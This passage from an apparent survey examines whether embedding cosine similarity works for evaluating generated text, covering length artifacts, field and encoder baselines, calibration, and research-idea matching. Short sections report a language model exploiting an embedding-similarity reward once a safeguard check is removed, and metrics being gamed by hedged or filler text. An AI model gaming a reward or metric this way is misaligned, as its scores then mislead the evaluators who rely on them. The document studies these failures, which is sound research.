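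SPECTER uses the first token's vector instead of averaging the token vectors at the end. The first token still collects information from the rest of the text through attention, so Gao and colleagues treat its vector as another weighted average. Their argument leaves out several parts of the network, and SPECTER wasn't among the five encoders they tested, so it remains uncertain how strongly length affects SPECTER2 scores.

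### Evidence that length hardly matters

Foland's summarisation metric combines a cosine with the ratio of the two texts' lengths, so it would count length twice if the embeddings also encoded length. To check, Foland had a language model write eight paraphrases of each of 490 paragraphs, some concise and some wordy. The cosine with the original was typically above 0.9 and fell only when the lengths were very different.

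Foland correlated each position of the embedding with the paraphrase's relative length. The correlations centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and all fell between −0.45 and 0.45. Foland concluded that no position is linked to length strongly enough to shift the cosine much.

The first result is reassuring for evaluators whose generated texts are close in length to their references. The second is less reassuring. With 490 independent paragraphs, chance would produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a correlation of 0.2 suggests that many positions carry a little information about length. Small contributions from hundreds of positions can add up in a cosine.

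The choice of encoder also helps explain Foland's finding. Random pairs of paragraphs scored near 0 with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so the part its embeddings share is small, and averaging can't raise the score much. The finding agrees with the nearly flat results for all-mpnet-base-v2 in the Reddit data and doesn't conflict with the rise under DeBERTa.

### An effect that was mostly length

In August 2026, Liu reported that conservative Reddit users had begun to write more alike after the release of ChatGPT, while progressive users had not. Liu measured similarity as the average cosine between DeBERTa embeddings of comments from the same group and month. Similarity among the conservatives had been falling, and after December 2022 it rose 0.0081 above the earlier trend.

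Three months later, *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) withdrew the finding. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. Their cosines fell as the comments got shorter, which looked like growing diversity, and levelled off when the length did, which looked like a break in the trend. The 0.064 rise in cosine between 10 and 150 words under DeBERTa is eight times the reported effect.

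Liu and Shu used a placebo to measure how much length contributed. They replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from all groups and months, and repeated the analysis 50 times. This kept the lengths but discarded the topic, author, date and political side. The difference between the two political groups was 0.0089 with the original comments and 0.0072 on average with the placebo, so length alone reproduced 81% of the effect.

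Short comments from 2019 might still differ in content from short comments from 2024, so Liu and Shu also ran a simulation that held content fixed by cutting the same 8,000 long comments to the lengths seen in each group and month. The simulation reproduced 78% of the difference under DeBERTa and 96% under BGE. Under all-mpnet-base-v2 the difference was much smaller, at 0.0031, but the simulation reproduced all of it, so even an encoder that looks insensitive to length can produce a small false effect.

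On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the error went in the opposite direction. After ChatGPT appeared, the average answer grew from 103 to 109 words on one large technical site and from 95 to 110 words on another. Similarity between answers, measured with DeBERTa, rose, but it rose even more in the placebo. With all-mpnet-base-v2, similarity fell with length up to about 40 words, so an evaluator can't assume that longer texts always score higher.

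The problem may affect other research. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that used embeddings to measure how alike texts are. They could not confirm that any of the 12 studies comparing different periods had adjusted the similarity for length.

### Controlling for length

The simplest remedy is to ask every model for texts about as long as the references and report the lengths they actually produce.

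If lengths still vary, the evaluator can group texts by length and compare them within each group. Liu sorted comments into five groups, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, averaged the cosine within each, and weighted the five averages equally. A month then doesn't get a lower score just because it has more short comments.

With this measure and all-mpnet-base-v2, the conservatives' shift after ChatGPT fell from 0.96 standard deviations in the original analysis to 0.13 and was no longer statistically significant. The difference between the two political groups also disappeared, but that test could reliably detect only differences of about 3.5 standard deviations or more, so this is weak evidence that the groups don't differ.

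Liu's length strata suit short comments. Most abstracts and reviews would fall in the top stratum, which includes everything over 86 words, so an evaluator would need to set different boundaries for them.

The placebo also works for scoring generated texts against references. The evaluator replaces each generated text with one of the same length, written for a different reference, and rescores. If model A averages 0.74 and model B 0.70, and their placebos average 0.52 and 0.49, length would account for about 0.03 of the 0.04 gap between the models. This estimate is rough because extra length raises the scores of unrelated texts but can lower those of correct ones. The method reuses the existing embeddings in new pairings.

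Centering, which subtracts the average embedding from each vector, is a riskier remedy and doesn't remove the length effect. With DeBERTa, the Reddit comments had an average centered cosine with each other of 0.337 when cut to 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150, because very short and very long comments each formed a cluster away from the average. Centering can also reverse a real effect, as Liu and Shu found with data from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser.

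In that experiment, people wrote short stories either after seeing an idea from an AI model or without help. The stories written with an AI idea were more alike. Liu and Shu found the same with three encoders when they used the raw embeddings. But when they centered the embeddings and rescaled them to length 1, the stories written with an AI idea looked less alike than the unaided ones with all three encoders.

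For example, suppose that, after centering, two AI-assisted stories are at (−2, 2) and (−2, −2), and two unassisted stories are at (4, 3) and (4, −3). The AI-assisted stories are closer together, at a distance of 4 rather than 6, but their cosine is 0, while the cosine of the unassisted stories is 0.28. Cosine rescales all the vectors to the same length, which enlarges the differences between short vectors relative to those between long ones.

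In the real data, the AI-assisted stories lay closer to the average, partly because they made up about two thirds of the collection. Generic text from a language model could also lie near the centre of an evaluation's collection.

Liu and Shu recommend measures that don't rescale the vectors after centering, such as the squared distance of each story from its group's average, which recovered the original effect under all three encoders. For a single pair of texts, though, choosing squared distance over raw cosine makes no difference, because both rank pairs of vectors of length 1 identically. The evaluator still needs a baseline from unrelated texts of the same lengths.

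## Does the score carry over between fields and kinds of text?

Two texts can match equally well and still get a different cosine in another field, in another format or with another encoder.

### Another field

Papers in a narrow specialism share vocabulary, methods and references, so their embeddings have much in common. Suppose every embedding has length 1, and 0.80 of its squared length comes from a part common to all papers, 0.05 from the field, 0.05 from the specialism and 0.10 from the individual paper. If these parts are at right angles, two unrelated papers have a cosine similarity of 0.80 when they come from different fields, 0.85 when they share only a field and 0.90 when they share a specialism.

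If two papers come from different specialisms of one field and their individual parts have a cosine of 0.5, they score 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.90, the same as two unrelated papers from one specialism. A cutoff of 0.88 accepts both pairs, and a cutoff of 0.92 rejects both.

*Bibliographic Coupling as Weak Supervision for Adapting Scientific Embeddings* (Neruda, Vidnerová and colleagues, 2026) measured this crowding in 704 papers on artificial consciousness. With SPECTER2 and its proximity adapter, the average cosine between two papers was 0.910, with a standard deviation of 0.026. Of the 247,456 possible pairs, 28,202 (11%) passed a cutoff of 0.94. The collection includes philosophy, robotics and neuroscience, so many of these papers have little in common beyond the general subject. Choi's median for transport papers was much lower, 0.833, though the version of SPECTER2 may explain some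 of the gap.

Neruda and colleagues then trained a small set of extra weights on pairs of papers that share at least three references. The average score fell to 0.866, the standard deviation rose to 0.059, and only 4% of pairs still passed the cutoff. This doesn't show that the new scores are more accurate, because the researchers trained and tested on the same papers and judged the clusters by groupings that came from each encoder's own scores.

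Search performance also differs between fields. *MUSES* (2026) tests how well a search finds the literature behind a researcher's next paper. With SPECTER2, the search returned a hit in its first 100 results in 56% of cases in the life sciences, 47% in the physical sciences and 32% in computer science and mathematics. The last figure is based on only 65 cases and has an interval from 22% to 45%. The researchers warn that these comparisons don't show that the field causes the difference.

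An encoder trained on scientific papers isn't necessarily better on specialist text. Kumar and Kumar (2026), in *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics*, took 2,500 papers from seven physics categories and measured what share of each paper's five nearest neighbours came from its own category. The share was 0.68 for SPECTER2, which was trained on scientific papers, and 0.69 for each of two general-purpose encoders, Nomic and Qwen3. The test is coarse because any neighbour from the right category counts as correct, regardless of its specific claims.

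### The same method in two fields

Field affects the score most when two papers solve the same problem under different names. For example, control engineers say "Kalman filter" where pharmacologists say "Bayesian forecasting." In *Same Problem, Different Field*, Kulikowski (2026) had a language model rewrite each of ten papers twice, once changing the field but keeping the computation, and once changing the computation but keeping the field.

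The abstracts had an average cosine of 0.50 with the originals after the change of field and 0.55 after the change of computation. Changing the field therefore lowered the cosine at least as much as changing the computation did, but with ten papers, the gap of 0.05 is too small to show that field matters more.

Kulikowski also ranked 5,812 pairs of papers from different fields, of which 210 used the same underlying method. The table gives the average precision, which is 1 if all 210 rank above the rest and about 0.04 for a random order. The last column shows the result after a language model described each paper's computation without naming the field or the method.

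| Representation | Abstracts | Descriptions of the computation |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF word counts | 0.222 | 0.513 |
| MiniLM | 0.203 | 0.407 |
| SPECTER2 | 0.182 | 0.347 |
| E5-large | 0.144 | 0.422 |
| SPECTER | 0.095 | 0.300 |

Kulikowski blames citation training, which groups papers by field. That may explain SPECTER's last place, but E5-large, a general-purpose encoder, did worse than SPECTER2 on the abstracts. The abstracts are probably part of the problem, since most of their words concern the application. The descriptions improved the ranking under every encoder.

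An evaluator who scores generated ideas against abstracts could therefore miss an idea that applies a known method to a new field. An idea with the wrong method could score higher if it stays in the reference's field.

### Another kind of text

Evaluators often compare texts written for different purposes, such as a proposal and an abstract. In *Discoverability matters*, Maddi, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared patents with the papers they cite, using SPECTER2 on the abstracts of about two million pairs. They chose cosine partly because they thought it reduces the effect of differences in length and writing style, but they didn't test this. Differences in either can still affect the cosine.

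Patents and the papers they cite scored between 0.886 and 0.892 on average, depending on how readers could access the cited paper. Maddi and colleagues take this as a sign of very high relevance, but they give no scores for patents paired with unrelated papers. Arbitrary pairs of papers on artificial consciousness average higher, at 0.910, and 11% of them reached 0.94, compared with 1% of the patent pairs.

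Rose, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning*, tested part of the assumption. For each patent, an encoder had to rank five cited papers above 25 random ones from a similar period. Mean average precision, out of 100, was 89.9 for SPECTER2, 93.1 for Pat-SPECTER (their version of SPECTER2, trained further on patents) and 93.2 for the general-purpose GTE-large. SPECTER2 can therefore rank papers by their relevance to a patent.

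The test doesn't show that a score between a patent and a paper means the same as a score between two papers. All 30 candidates are papers, so a difference in style between patents and papers lowers all their scores by a similar amount and hardly affects the ranking. Random papers are also easy to reject by subject. Rose and colleagues found that Pat-SPECTER's cosines cluster around 0.86 and never fall below 0.7, and they warn against interpreting the absolute values. If SPECTER2 behaves similarly, an average of 0.89 for cited papers may be only slightly above the level for unrelated ones.

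In a much larger pool of papers, the cited paper was among the patent's 1,000 nearest papers for only 13% of about 16 million citations from patents to papers. Some of these citations are legal formalities, and a paper outside the first 1,000 can still be relevant when the pool contains millions. Even so, the result suggests that a high average cosine does not confirm a close link.

The two patent studies also appear to order the fields differently. Maddi and colleagues found higher cosines for papers in health and the life sciences than for papers in the physical sciences. In the regression by Rose and colleagues, patents in chemistry and in "human necessities", a class that includes medicine, were less likely to have the cited paper among their nearest 1,000 papers, while patents in physics and electricity were more likely to. Crowding could explain both results, because in a dense field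 a cited paper can have a high cosine with the patent while thousands of other papers score higher. This explanation is a guess, since the studies used different encoders and definitions of field.

Small differences in format can also affect the score. Rose and colleagues removed section headings and copyright statements from abstracts because this text can make papers from the same journals look alike.

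Whether the encoder gets a title, an abstract or both makes a larger difference. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, embedded the same 52,000 papers in all three ways. With SPECTER, switching from both to titles alone replaced 61% of a paper's 25 nearest neighbours, and switching to abstracts alone replaced 31%. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the figures were 52% and 18%.

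*The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024) used SPECTER on titles alone because its database lacked ordinary abstracts, and assumed this would not change general trends. That may be true of trends, but leaving out abstracts often changes whether a text matches a particular paper.

An evaluator can measure the effect of format by having a language model restate published papers in the same format as the generated texts, such as one-paragraph ideas. The cosine between each restatement and the original paper's abstract shows how high a true match scores in that format. The cosines with other papers' abstracts give the baseline for texts that don't match.

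### Another encoder

Treny Ortega's main experiment kept the texts fixed and changed the encoder. It used the titles and abstracts of 500,000 papers from 2000 to 2024 in 26 fields. The ten encoders included SPECTER, SPECTER2, BERT, all-mpnet-base-v2 and two models for biomedical text. For each encoder, Treny Ortega listed the 25 papers with the highest cosine to a given paper, then counted how many appeared on two encoders' lists.

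In a search of papers from the same field and five-year period, two encoders' lists of 25 papers overlapped by 30.3% on average, or about eight papers. In a search of 400,000 papers from all fields and years, the lists overlapped by 17.5%, or four to five papers. Removing duplicates and doubtful records raised the 30.3% by less than one percentage point.

The broad arrangement of fields was much more stable across encoders. Treny Ortega averaged the embeddings of 256 papers from each field to get its centre, then used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare how different encoders arranged the centres. CKA is close to 1 when two encoders give similar arrangements. The average CKA was 0.94 for fields and 0.91 for 217 narrower specialties. It was about 0.63 both for papers shuffled into random groups and for individual papers within a field.

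Encoders can therefore agree on which fields are close together but disagree on which paper is closest to a given text. The disagreement varied by field. In samples of 2,048 papers, CKA was 0.55 for medicine and 0.77 for energy. Leaving out the two biomedical encoders raised the figure for medicine only to 0.56.

The choice of encoder can also reverse a comparison between fields. Treny Ortega measured how widely each field's embeddings spread and compared all 325 pairs of fields. In 81% of the pairs, at least two encoders consistently ranked the two fields in opposite orders. Many of the differences were small, and counting only those above 5% lowered the share to 30%. A claim that generated ideas are more varied in one field than in another could also depend on the encoder.

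Four of the ten encoders were not trained to compare whole texts, which probably lowered the overlap between neighbour lists. The study also has no human judgments, so it can't show which encoder's neighbours are better.

Two encoders with similar test results may still choose different neighbours. Each could choose 17 of 25 neighbours from the right category, as SPECTER2 and Nomic nearly do in physics, and have few papers in common.

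Encoders also differ in how high their scores tend to be. *Investigating the originality of scientific papers across time and domain* (2025) measures originality by how far apart a paper's sentence embeddings lie. Average originality was about 0.60 with BERT and 0.65 with SciBERT, and the two agreed less in the life sciences and biomedicine than elsewhere. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) matches pieces of program code with a separate cutoff for each encoder, and the highest was 1.73 times the lowest.

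### Frequent words

In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared cosines between BERT's word vectors with human judgments. For words that were frequent in BERT's training data, cosine understated similarity both to other uses of the same word and to other words, even after they controlled for words with several meanings. They suspected that BERT arranges frequent and rare words differently, but gave a formal argument only for two-dimensional vectors.

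A year later, *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) linked the error to vector length, which is greater for frequent words. Its correction reduces each length in the cosine formula by a factor that depends on the word's frequency. For example, two vectors of length 10 with a dot product of 60 have a cosine of 0.60. If the correction multiplies each length by 0.9, the score rises to 60/81, or 0.74. On a collection of human ratings of the same word in two contexts, the method accurately corrected the underestimation.

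BERTScore is more susceptible to this effect than a single-vector score because it compares token vectors directly. Neither study tested encoders such as SPECTER2, which are trained further to compare whole texts. A field's technical terms may be rare in an encoder's training data, so word frequency could contribute to differences between fields, but these experiments don't measure that.

### A baseline for each combination

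Scores from different fields, kinds of text or encoders need separate baselines before anyone averages or compares them. Suppose two systems write research ideas that match no reference text, so each idea scores exactly its field's baseline. The baseline is 0.91 in one field and 0.83 in the other, roughly the levels for artificial consciousness and transport. If system A writes 80% of its ideas in the first field and system B writes 20% there, A averages 0.894 and B averages 0.846. The 0.048 gap comes entirely from the choice of field.

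Subtracting a baseline from each score removes the gap between fields and kinds of text, provided the baseline pairs have the same encoder, field and kinds of text as the scored pairs. Ye and colleagues computed subfield baselines of this kind for BioEVAL. For a generated proposal, the baseline is its score against the abstracts of other papers in its field. The study of criticism in science reports percentile ranks instead of raw cosines, which also puts scores on a common scale.

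*Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) recommends calibrating the similarity cutoff separately for every combination of encoder and document domain. Two or more people mark the topic boundaries in 20 to 50 documents, then a program tries cutoffs from 0.50 to 0.90 and keeps the one that best matches their boundaries. *More of the same?* (2026) uses a single cutoff of 0.84 to count matching passages in papers from eight fields, then repeats the analysis in each field with cutoffs from 0.82 to 0.90. The matches increased over time in most fields and at most cutoffs. This supports the trend within those fields but doesn't make the amount of matching comparable between them.

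If human ratings are available, an evaluator can convert each encoder's cosines to the scale of the ratings. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) tests three ways of doing this, one of which is a sigmoid curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a c + b)}}$$

where c is the cosine, and a and b are fitted separately for each encoder. With a = 20 and b = −18, a cosine of 0.80 becomes 0.12. With a = 10 and b = −5, the same cosine becomes 0.95. After calibration, one cutoff selected pairs with nearly the same precision whatever the encoder. The conversion preserves the order of the pairs, so it can't correct an encoder that ranks a wrong answer above a right one. Ratings of everyday sentences may also give the wrong curve for a narrow scientific field.

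Another option is to combine ranks instead of scores. Kumar and Kumar do this to merge SPECTER2's results with those of BM25, a word-matching formula. Each paper's combined score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the two lists. A paper that ranks fifth on both lists gets 0.031, while one that ranks first on one list and fortieth on the other gets 0.026. The same method can merge the lists of two encoders whose cosines have different ranges.

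Two encoders can return different nearest papers even with a baseline or calibration curve. If the result depends on a particular match, the evaluator can repeat the search with a second encoder and have a person read the papers where the matches differ.

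## Does a higher score mean a better text?

If the encoder measures closeness well, a high score shows that a generated text is close to its reference, but not necessarily that the text is good. The table shows three ways in which closeness and quality can differ, using invented answers about how to keep bread fresh.

| Case | Reference | Generated answer | Likely score | Good advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
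| Another good answer | Freeze it in slices on the day you buy it | Keep it in a paper bag in a closed bread bin | Low | Yes |
| Poor reference | Keep it in the fridge | Store it in the refrigerator | High | No, bread goes stale faster in a fridge |
| One decisive error | Freeze it in slices on the day you buy it | Freeze it in slices ten days after you buy it | High | No |

A better encoder might detect the wrong timing in the last answer. But even a perfect measure of closeness to the reference would score the fridge answer above the bread bin answer.

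Current encoders are far from perfect at measuring similarity. *SEFORA* describes even its best set-up as too unreliable for evaluation. A better measure of similarity would help with only part of the problem. Ajith and colleagues built an LLM judge that agrees with experts almost as well as the experts agree with each other, but those experts were ranking similarity, not quality.

### Good and bad translations with almost the same score

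Even a bad translation usually keeps most of the original's meaning, which makes translation a hard case for embedding similarity. Zaikis, Biondo and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Similarity Is Not Quality Estimation*, studied a system at the translation company Welocalize that decides which machine translations can go out without human review. The company had replaced the system's original model, from the COMET family trained on human quality ratings, with the cosine similarity between the Gemini embeddings of a source text and its translation.

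The researchers tested the new score on 10,000 text segments, mostly English, with translations into 38 languages. People had judged 41% of the translations acceptable. The cosines clustered between 0.94 and 0.99, averaging 0.951 for acceptable translations and 0.947 for the others. The AUROC for telling the two groups apart was only 0.627. A translation that drops a "not" or gets a number wrong still covers the same topic and mentions the same things, so its embedding hardly changes.

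Several attempts to improve the score failed. Five of the embeddings' 1,536 dimensions contributed about a quarter of the total cosine, but removing them barely changed the ranking because they added nearly the same amount to every score. Spreading the scores over a wider range kept them in the same order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.627. Combining the cosine with other distances between the two embeddings lowered the AUROC to 0.561.

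Information from outside the embeddings did help. Zaikis and colleagues trained a classifier on 7,000 of the segments, using the cosine and surface features of the text. On the other 3,000, its AUROC was 0.751, and the surface features contributed more than the cosine.

Some of this gain may have little to do with translation quality. The segments came from six customer accounts, and the share of acceptable translations ranged from 27% in one account to 78% in another. Ranking the segments only by their account's share of acceptable translations would give an AUROC of about 0.60. A classifier could therefore improve its AUROC by picking up features typical of an account. Zaikis and colleagues don't list the surface features, so it is unclear how much this mattered.

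They attribute cosine's weakness to the detail it loses by reducing two embeddings to one number. COMET keeps the difference in each position and learns which differences matter, but its AUROC on the same data was only 0.631. So keeping the detail didn't help much here, and the human labels may be hard to predict.

The study compares a translation with its source, and scores against a reference translation might spread differently. Its result applies best to tasks where every output covers the same content, such as summarizing a single article. An answer to an open question can be about the wrong subject, which cosine similarity can often detect.

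### Why a vague text can score well

Many tasks have several good answers, and the reference is only one of them. Suppose a system writes a text without knowing which reference the evaluator will use. The possible references have embeddings r₁ to rₙ of length 1 and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the generated text has the embedding g, also of length 1. Each cosine is then a dot product, so the expected score is

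$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(g, r)] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \,(g \cdot r_i) = g \cdot m, \qquad m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i r_i$$

where m is the mean reference vector. Because g has length 1, g · m is the length of m times the cosine of the angle between g and m. The best g therefore points in the same direction as m, and its expected score is the length of m.

For example, suppose two references are equally likely and have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). A text whose embedding matches one of them scores 1 half the time and 0 half the time, averaging 0.5. A text with embedding (0.707, 0.707), which points in the same direction as the mean vector (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.707 against either reference. It has the higher average even though it matches neither reference well.

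*On objective mismatch in molecular retrieval from tandem mass spectrometry* (2026) proves a similar result for predictions that contain only zeros and ones. For the same two references, its rule selects (1, 1), which again scores 0.707, although neither reference has a 1 in both positions.

The advantage shrinks when the references are similar or when the system can predict fairly well which one to expect. The table shows the effect of similarity for two equally likely references.

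| Cosine between the references | Average when committing to one | Average at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

If the embeddings of two references are at a right angle and one reference has a probability of 0.9, a text that matches that reference has an expected score of 0.900, while the best compromise between the two has an expected score of 0.906.

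A pass/fail cutoff discourages vague text only if the encoder places different answers far enough apart. With two equally likely references at a right angle and a cutoff of 0.8, a text that matches one reference passes half the time, and a text whose embedding is midway between them never passes. If the references instead have a cosine of 0.9 with each other and the cutoff is 0.96, the matching text still passes half the time, but the midway text always passes. Scoring against all the possible references and keeping the highest cosine removes the incentive to be vague, because a text that matches any one of them then scores 1.

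The same argument applies to a whole field. If a text's embedding pointed in the same direction as the mean embedding of a large collection, its average score against the texts in that collection would be about the square root of the average cosine between them. For the papers on artificial consciousness that Neruda and colleagues embedded, that is √0.910, or about 0.954. This is above the cutoff of 0.94, which few pairs of real papers passed.

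The derivation doesn't guarantee that any real text has such an embedding. The embedding of a sentence that mentions two answers may lie between theirs or somewhere else. A system can only pick the most central text it can write. Some developers do this on purpose with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes. A model writes several outputs, and a program keeps the one with the highest average similarity to the rest. The method is meant to protect against errors in the model's probabilities, and an output that resembles many others is often a safe choice.

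A model trained to maximize average similarity can learn to raise the score without writing better text. In *DP-RFT*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write synthetic documents that resemble a private collection it never sees. The main reward for a document was its average embedding similarity to the whole collection, g · m in the formula. Because the researchers expected the model to exploit this reward, they set it to zero for any document that strayed too far from its prompt or from the requested length.

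When they removed this check in a test on medical abstracts, the average similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.56. That was above the 0.54 average among the real abstracts, although the closest matches were weaker, at 0.78 against 0.88. But the synthetic text became less useful for training. After training on it, the small language model GPT-2 predicted the next token of real abstracts correctly 36.85% of the time, down from 38.31% with the check. This fits the mean-vector argument but doesn't prove it, since the generator may have raised its reward in some way other than writing vaguely.

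*Sentence Embeddings as an intermediate target in end-to-end summarisation* (Zembrzuski and Mahamood, 2025) compares systems that turn up to 800 sentences of guest reviews into one sentence about what makes a hotel special. One system, Bottom-Up, kept recombining a few popular phrases it had learned. It wrote "pet friendliness" in 96 summaries, although the phrase fits only 9 of the references. For a hotel with a shared computer in the lobby, it wrote about free Wi-Fi and breakfast.

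Bottom-Up had the highest average cosine with the references, 0.513 compared with 0.512 for USEsum, the researchers' own system. USEsum scored highest on BLEU, ROUGE-L and a third word-based metric. Human evaluators checked 100 outputs from each system and scored how well they covered the reference's meaning, giving Bottom-Up 7.5 out of 100 and USEsum 10. They judged 91% of Bottom-Up's sentences grammatical, compared with 60% of USEsum's.

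These gaps in cosine and meaning are too small to show that cosine ranked the wrong system higher. Clearer evidence comes from a simpler baseline, which selects the review sentence closest to the sum of all the sentence embeddings and then has a summarising model rewrite it. In one experiment, the baseline had a higher cosine (0.471) than USEsum (0.448) and NeuSum (0.440), but the lowest score on every word-based metric. Zembrzuski and Mahamood conclude that cosine favours systems that average, as expected from the formula.

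But a central text isn't always worse. Bottom-Up wrote ten candidate summaries for each hotel, and the researchers kept the one whose embedding was closest to that of all the reviews together. This raised the cosine from 0.494 to 0.513 compared with the system's own first choice, and the three word-based metrics rose too.

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily metrics can be manipulated, including through vagueness. The researchers rewrite firm statements as hedged ones, so that "the method is effective" becomes "the method may have some merit", or add the same empty filler sentences to every text. A sound metric shouldn't reward either change. An LLM judge agreed best with human ratings on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, but it was vulnerable to such manipulation. A metric's agreement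 with people on ordinary texts therefore doesn't show how well it will work once developers train or select systems to score well on it.

Some of the metrics they study also compare the generated text with a reference from an unrelated task, which discounts phrases that would fit any reference. Subtracting a field baseline from each text's cosine has a similar effect. A generic text that scores 0.954 against every paper would get 0, while a text that scores 0.96 against its own reference and 0.91 against the others would get 0.05. The subtraction doesn't penalise a text that hedges between two plausible answers to the same question, because unrelated references resemble neither answer.

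### Is similarity to a reference the right target?

The objection to reference-based scoring is older than today's encoders. In their survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam call similarity to references a "red herring". They cite a 2008 study by Belz and Gatt of systems that write descriptions to help people pick out an object. The study found that a system's ability to write like a human may have nothing to do with how well people pick out the object.

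References can also be flawed. In many datasets that pair a table with a written description, the description contains facts that aren't in the table, and a system that invents similar facts gets a higher score. The more open-ended a task is, the smaller the share of good answers a few references can cover.

An encoder recognises paraphrases, but Gehrmann and colleagues argue that it must also generalise from an incomplete set of references, and the evidence they review suggests that it doesn't do this well. In one large comparison of summarisation metrics, embedding-based metrics agreed with human ratings no better than metrics based on shared words. Other work found that many similarity metrics measure whether two summaries share a topic much better than whether they share information. In another study, human ratings of how well a summary reads and how much of the source it covers were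 almost uncorrelated, so no single number could represent both.

Most of these studies predate current language models, which have made the problem worse because the reference may now be the weaker text. In *References Matter* (2025), three students of computational linguistics rated summaries of 48 documents without knowing who or what had written them. Claude 3.5's summaries scored at least as high as the human ones on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The students chose a Claude summary as the best one for its document 17% of the time, against 9% for a typical human summary. If the references are human summaries, a system that writes better ones gets no credit for the improvement and may score lower because of it.

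Human references also differ from each other. When the researchers scored each human summary against the others for the same document, the average ROUGE-L was between 25 and 29 out of 100 on three collections. Some of this difference is paraphrase, but the summaries also varied considerably when compared using embeddings.

*QGEval* (2024), a benchmark for systems that write questions, found that reference-based metrics also tend to favour models trained on example questions, because these models learn to write questions like the references. A general-purpose model that writes equally good questions in another style would score lower.

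In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) review how well automatic metrics agree with human ratings. They find that agreement varies from study to study and identify several causes.

- The references. In one study of news summaries, replacing the original references with ones by freelance writers improved the correlation between ROUGE-L and human ratings of faithfulness.
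- The people. One study of weather forecasts found that most metrics agreed better with non-experts than with experts.
- The aspect of quality. A 2005 study found that metrics captured the content of a text better than its fluency, and a 2009 study mostly found the reverse.
- The quality of the systems. Metrics are better at spotting poor systems than at separating good ones from average ones.

In one reviewed study, people preferred GPT-3's summaries, but reference-based metrics correlated negatively with human preference. Most of the evidence concerns word-based metrics and BERTScore, so it doesn't show how much a single-vector cosine's agreement with human judgments would vary.

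*Lexara-RF* (2026) evaluates assistants that answer questions about data with charts and text. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, had a correlation of 0.46 with human judgment, compared with 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.18 for BLEU, which measure shared words. At 0.46, BERTScore still ranked many answers differently from people. The metrics the researchers designed for the task did substantially better.

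For tasks with no obvious reference, evaluators can ask people to compare the outputs directly, as *Ideation Arena* (2026) does with more than 6,000 expert comparisons of research ideas.

### When average scores can still rank systems

None of this makes the average score useless for comparing systems, because a metric that is poor at judging single texts can still rank systems correctly when it averages over many. Suppose system A is better than system B, and this gives it an average cosine 0.01 higher. Individual scores vary around each average with a standard deviation of 0.1. A random text by A then outscores a random text by B only 53% of the time. With 1,000 independent texts from each, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

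$$0.1 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{1000}} \approx 0.0045$$

and A has the higher average about 99% of the time.

Averaging removes only random error. If B's texts are longer and gain 0.02 from length alone, B has the higher average about 99% of the time, and adding more texts makes this wrong ranking more likely. The defence of cosine therefore applies mainly to similar systems. Two versions of one model, given the same prompt and references, usually write texts of similar length, style and vagueness, so these biases largely cancel.

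The hotel summaries are some evidence that a higher score means a better text. USEsum and NeuSum both select review sentences and pass them to the same summarising model. USEsum had the higher cosine score (0.512 to 0.487), and human evaluators also rated it higher on meaning (10 points to 8) and grammar (60% to 56%). Zembrzuski and Mahamood recommend cosine for comparisons of this kind. Zaikis and colleagues expect embedding similarity to remain useful for ranking different translation engines, but they didn't test this.

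In *References Matter*, semantic metrics were also more stable than word-based ones. The researchers ranked the systems 100 times, each time with a different draw of one human summary per document as the reference. With BLEU and ROUGE, the rankings from different draws agreed only weakly or moderately, so two evaluators with equally good references could reach different conclusions. Rankings from metrics such as BLEURT, a version of BERT trained on human ratings, agreed better. A stable ranking can still be wrong, however, since a metric that always preferred the longest text would rank the systems the same way on every draw.

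Better references may help as much as a better metric. *BLEUBERI* (2025) found that when strong language models wrote the references for general instructions, even BLEU came surprisingly close to specialised reward models, which learn to predict human preferences. BLEU agreed with people more as the number of references grew.

The case for comparing systems by score is weakest when the systems are almost equally good. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a finding that metrics disagree with one another when the range of quality is narrow, whether the texts are all good or all bad. Oliva and colleagues report that machine translation metrics agree less with human judgments among the top systems and among systems of similar quality. Scores are therefore most useful for comparing systems that write in a similar way but differ clearly in quality. Versions of one model often write similarly but differ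 little in quality, so an evaluator who sees a gap of 0.002 between two of them should have people read a sample from both before choosing one.

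## What can a SPECTER match say about a machine-generated research idea?

A new research idea has no reference text, but an evaluator can check whether researchers later publish something close to it. In HindSight, Jiang limits the idea generator to literature from before June 2023 and looks for matches among papers published between then and December 2025.

### How HindSight scores an idea

Each idea consists of a problem and a proposed method, which HindSight joins and embeds with SPECTER2's base model, without an adapter. The 27,589 later papers cover ten AI topics, such as diffusion models and LLM agents. Each paper p among the 20 nearest that reaches the 0.96 cutoff gets an impact score

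$$h(p) = 0.6\,\hat{c}(p) + 0.4\,v(p)$$

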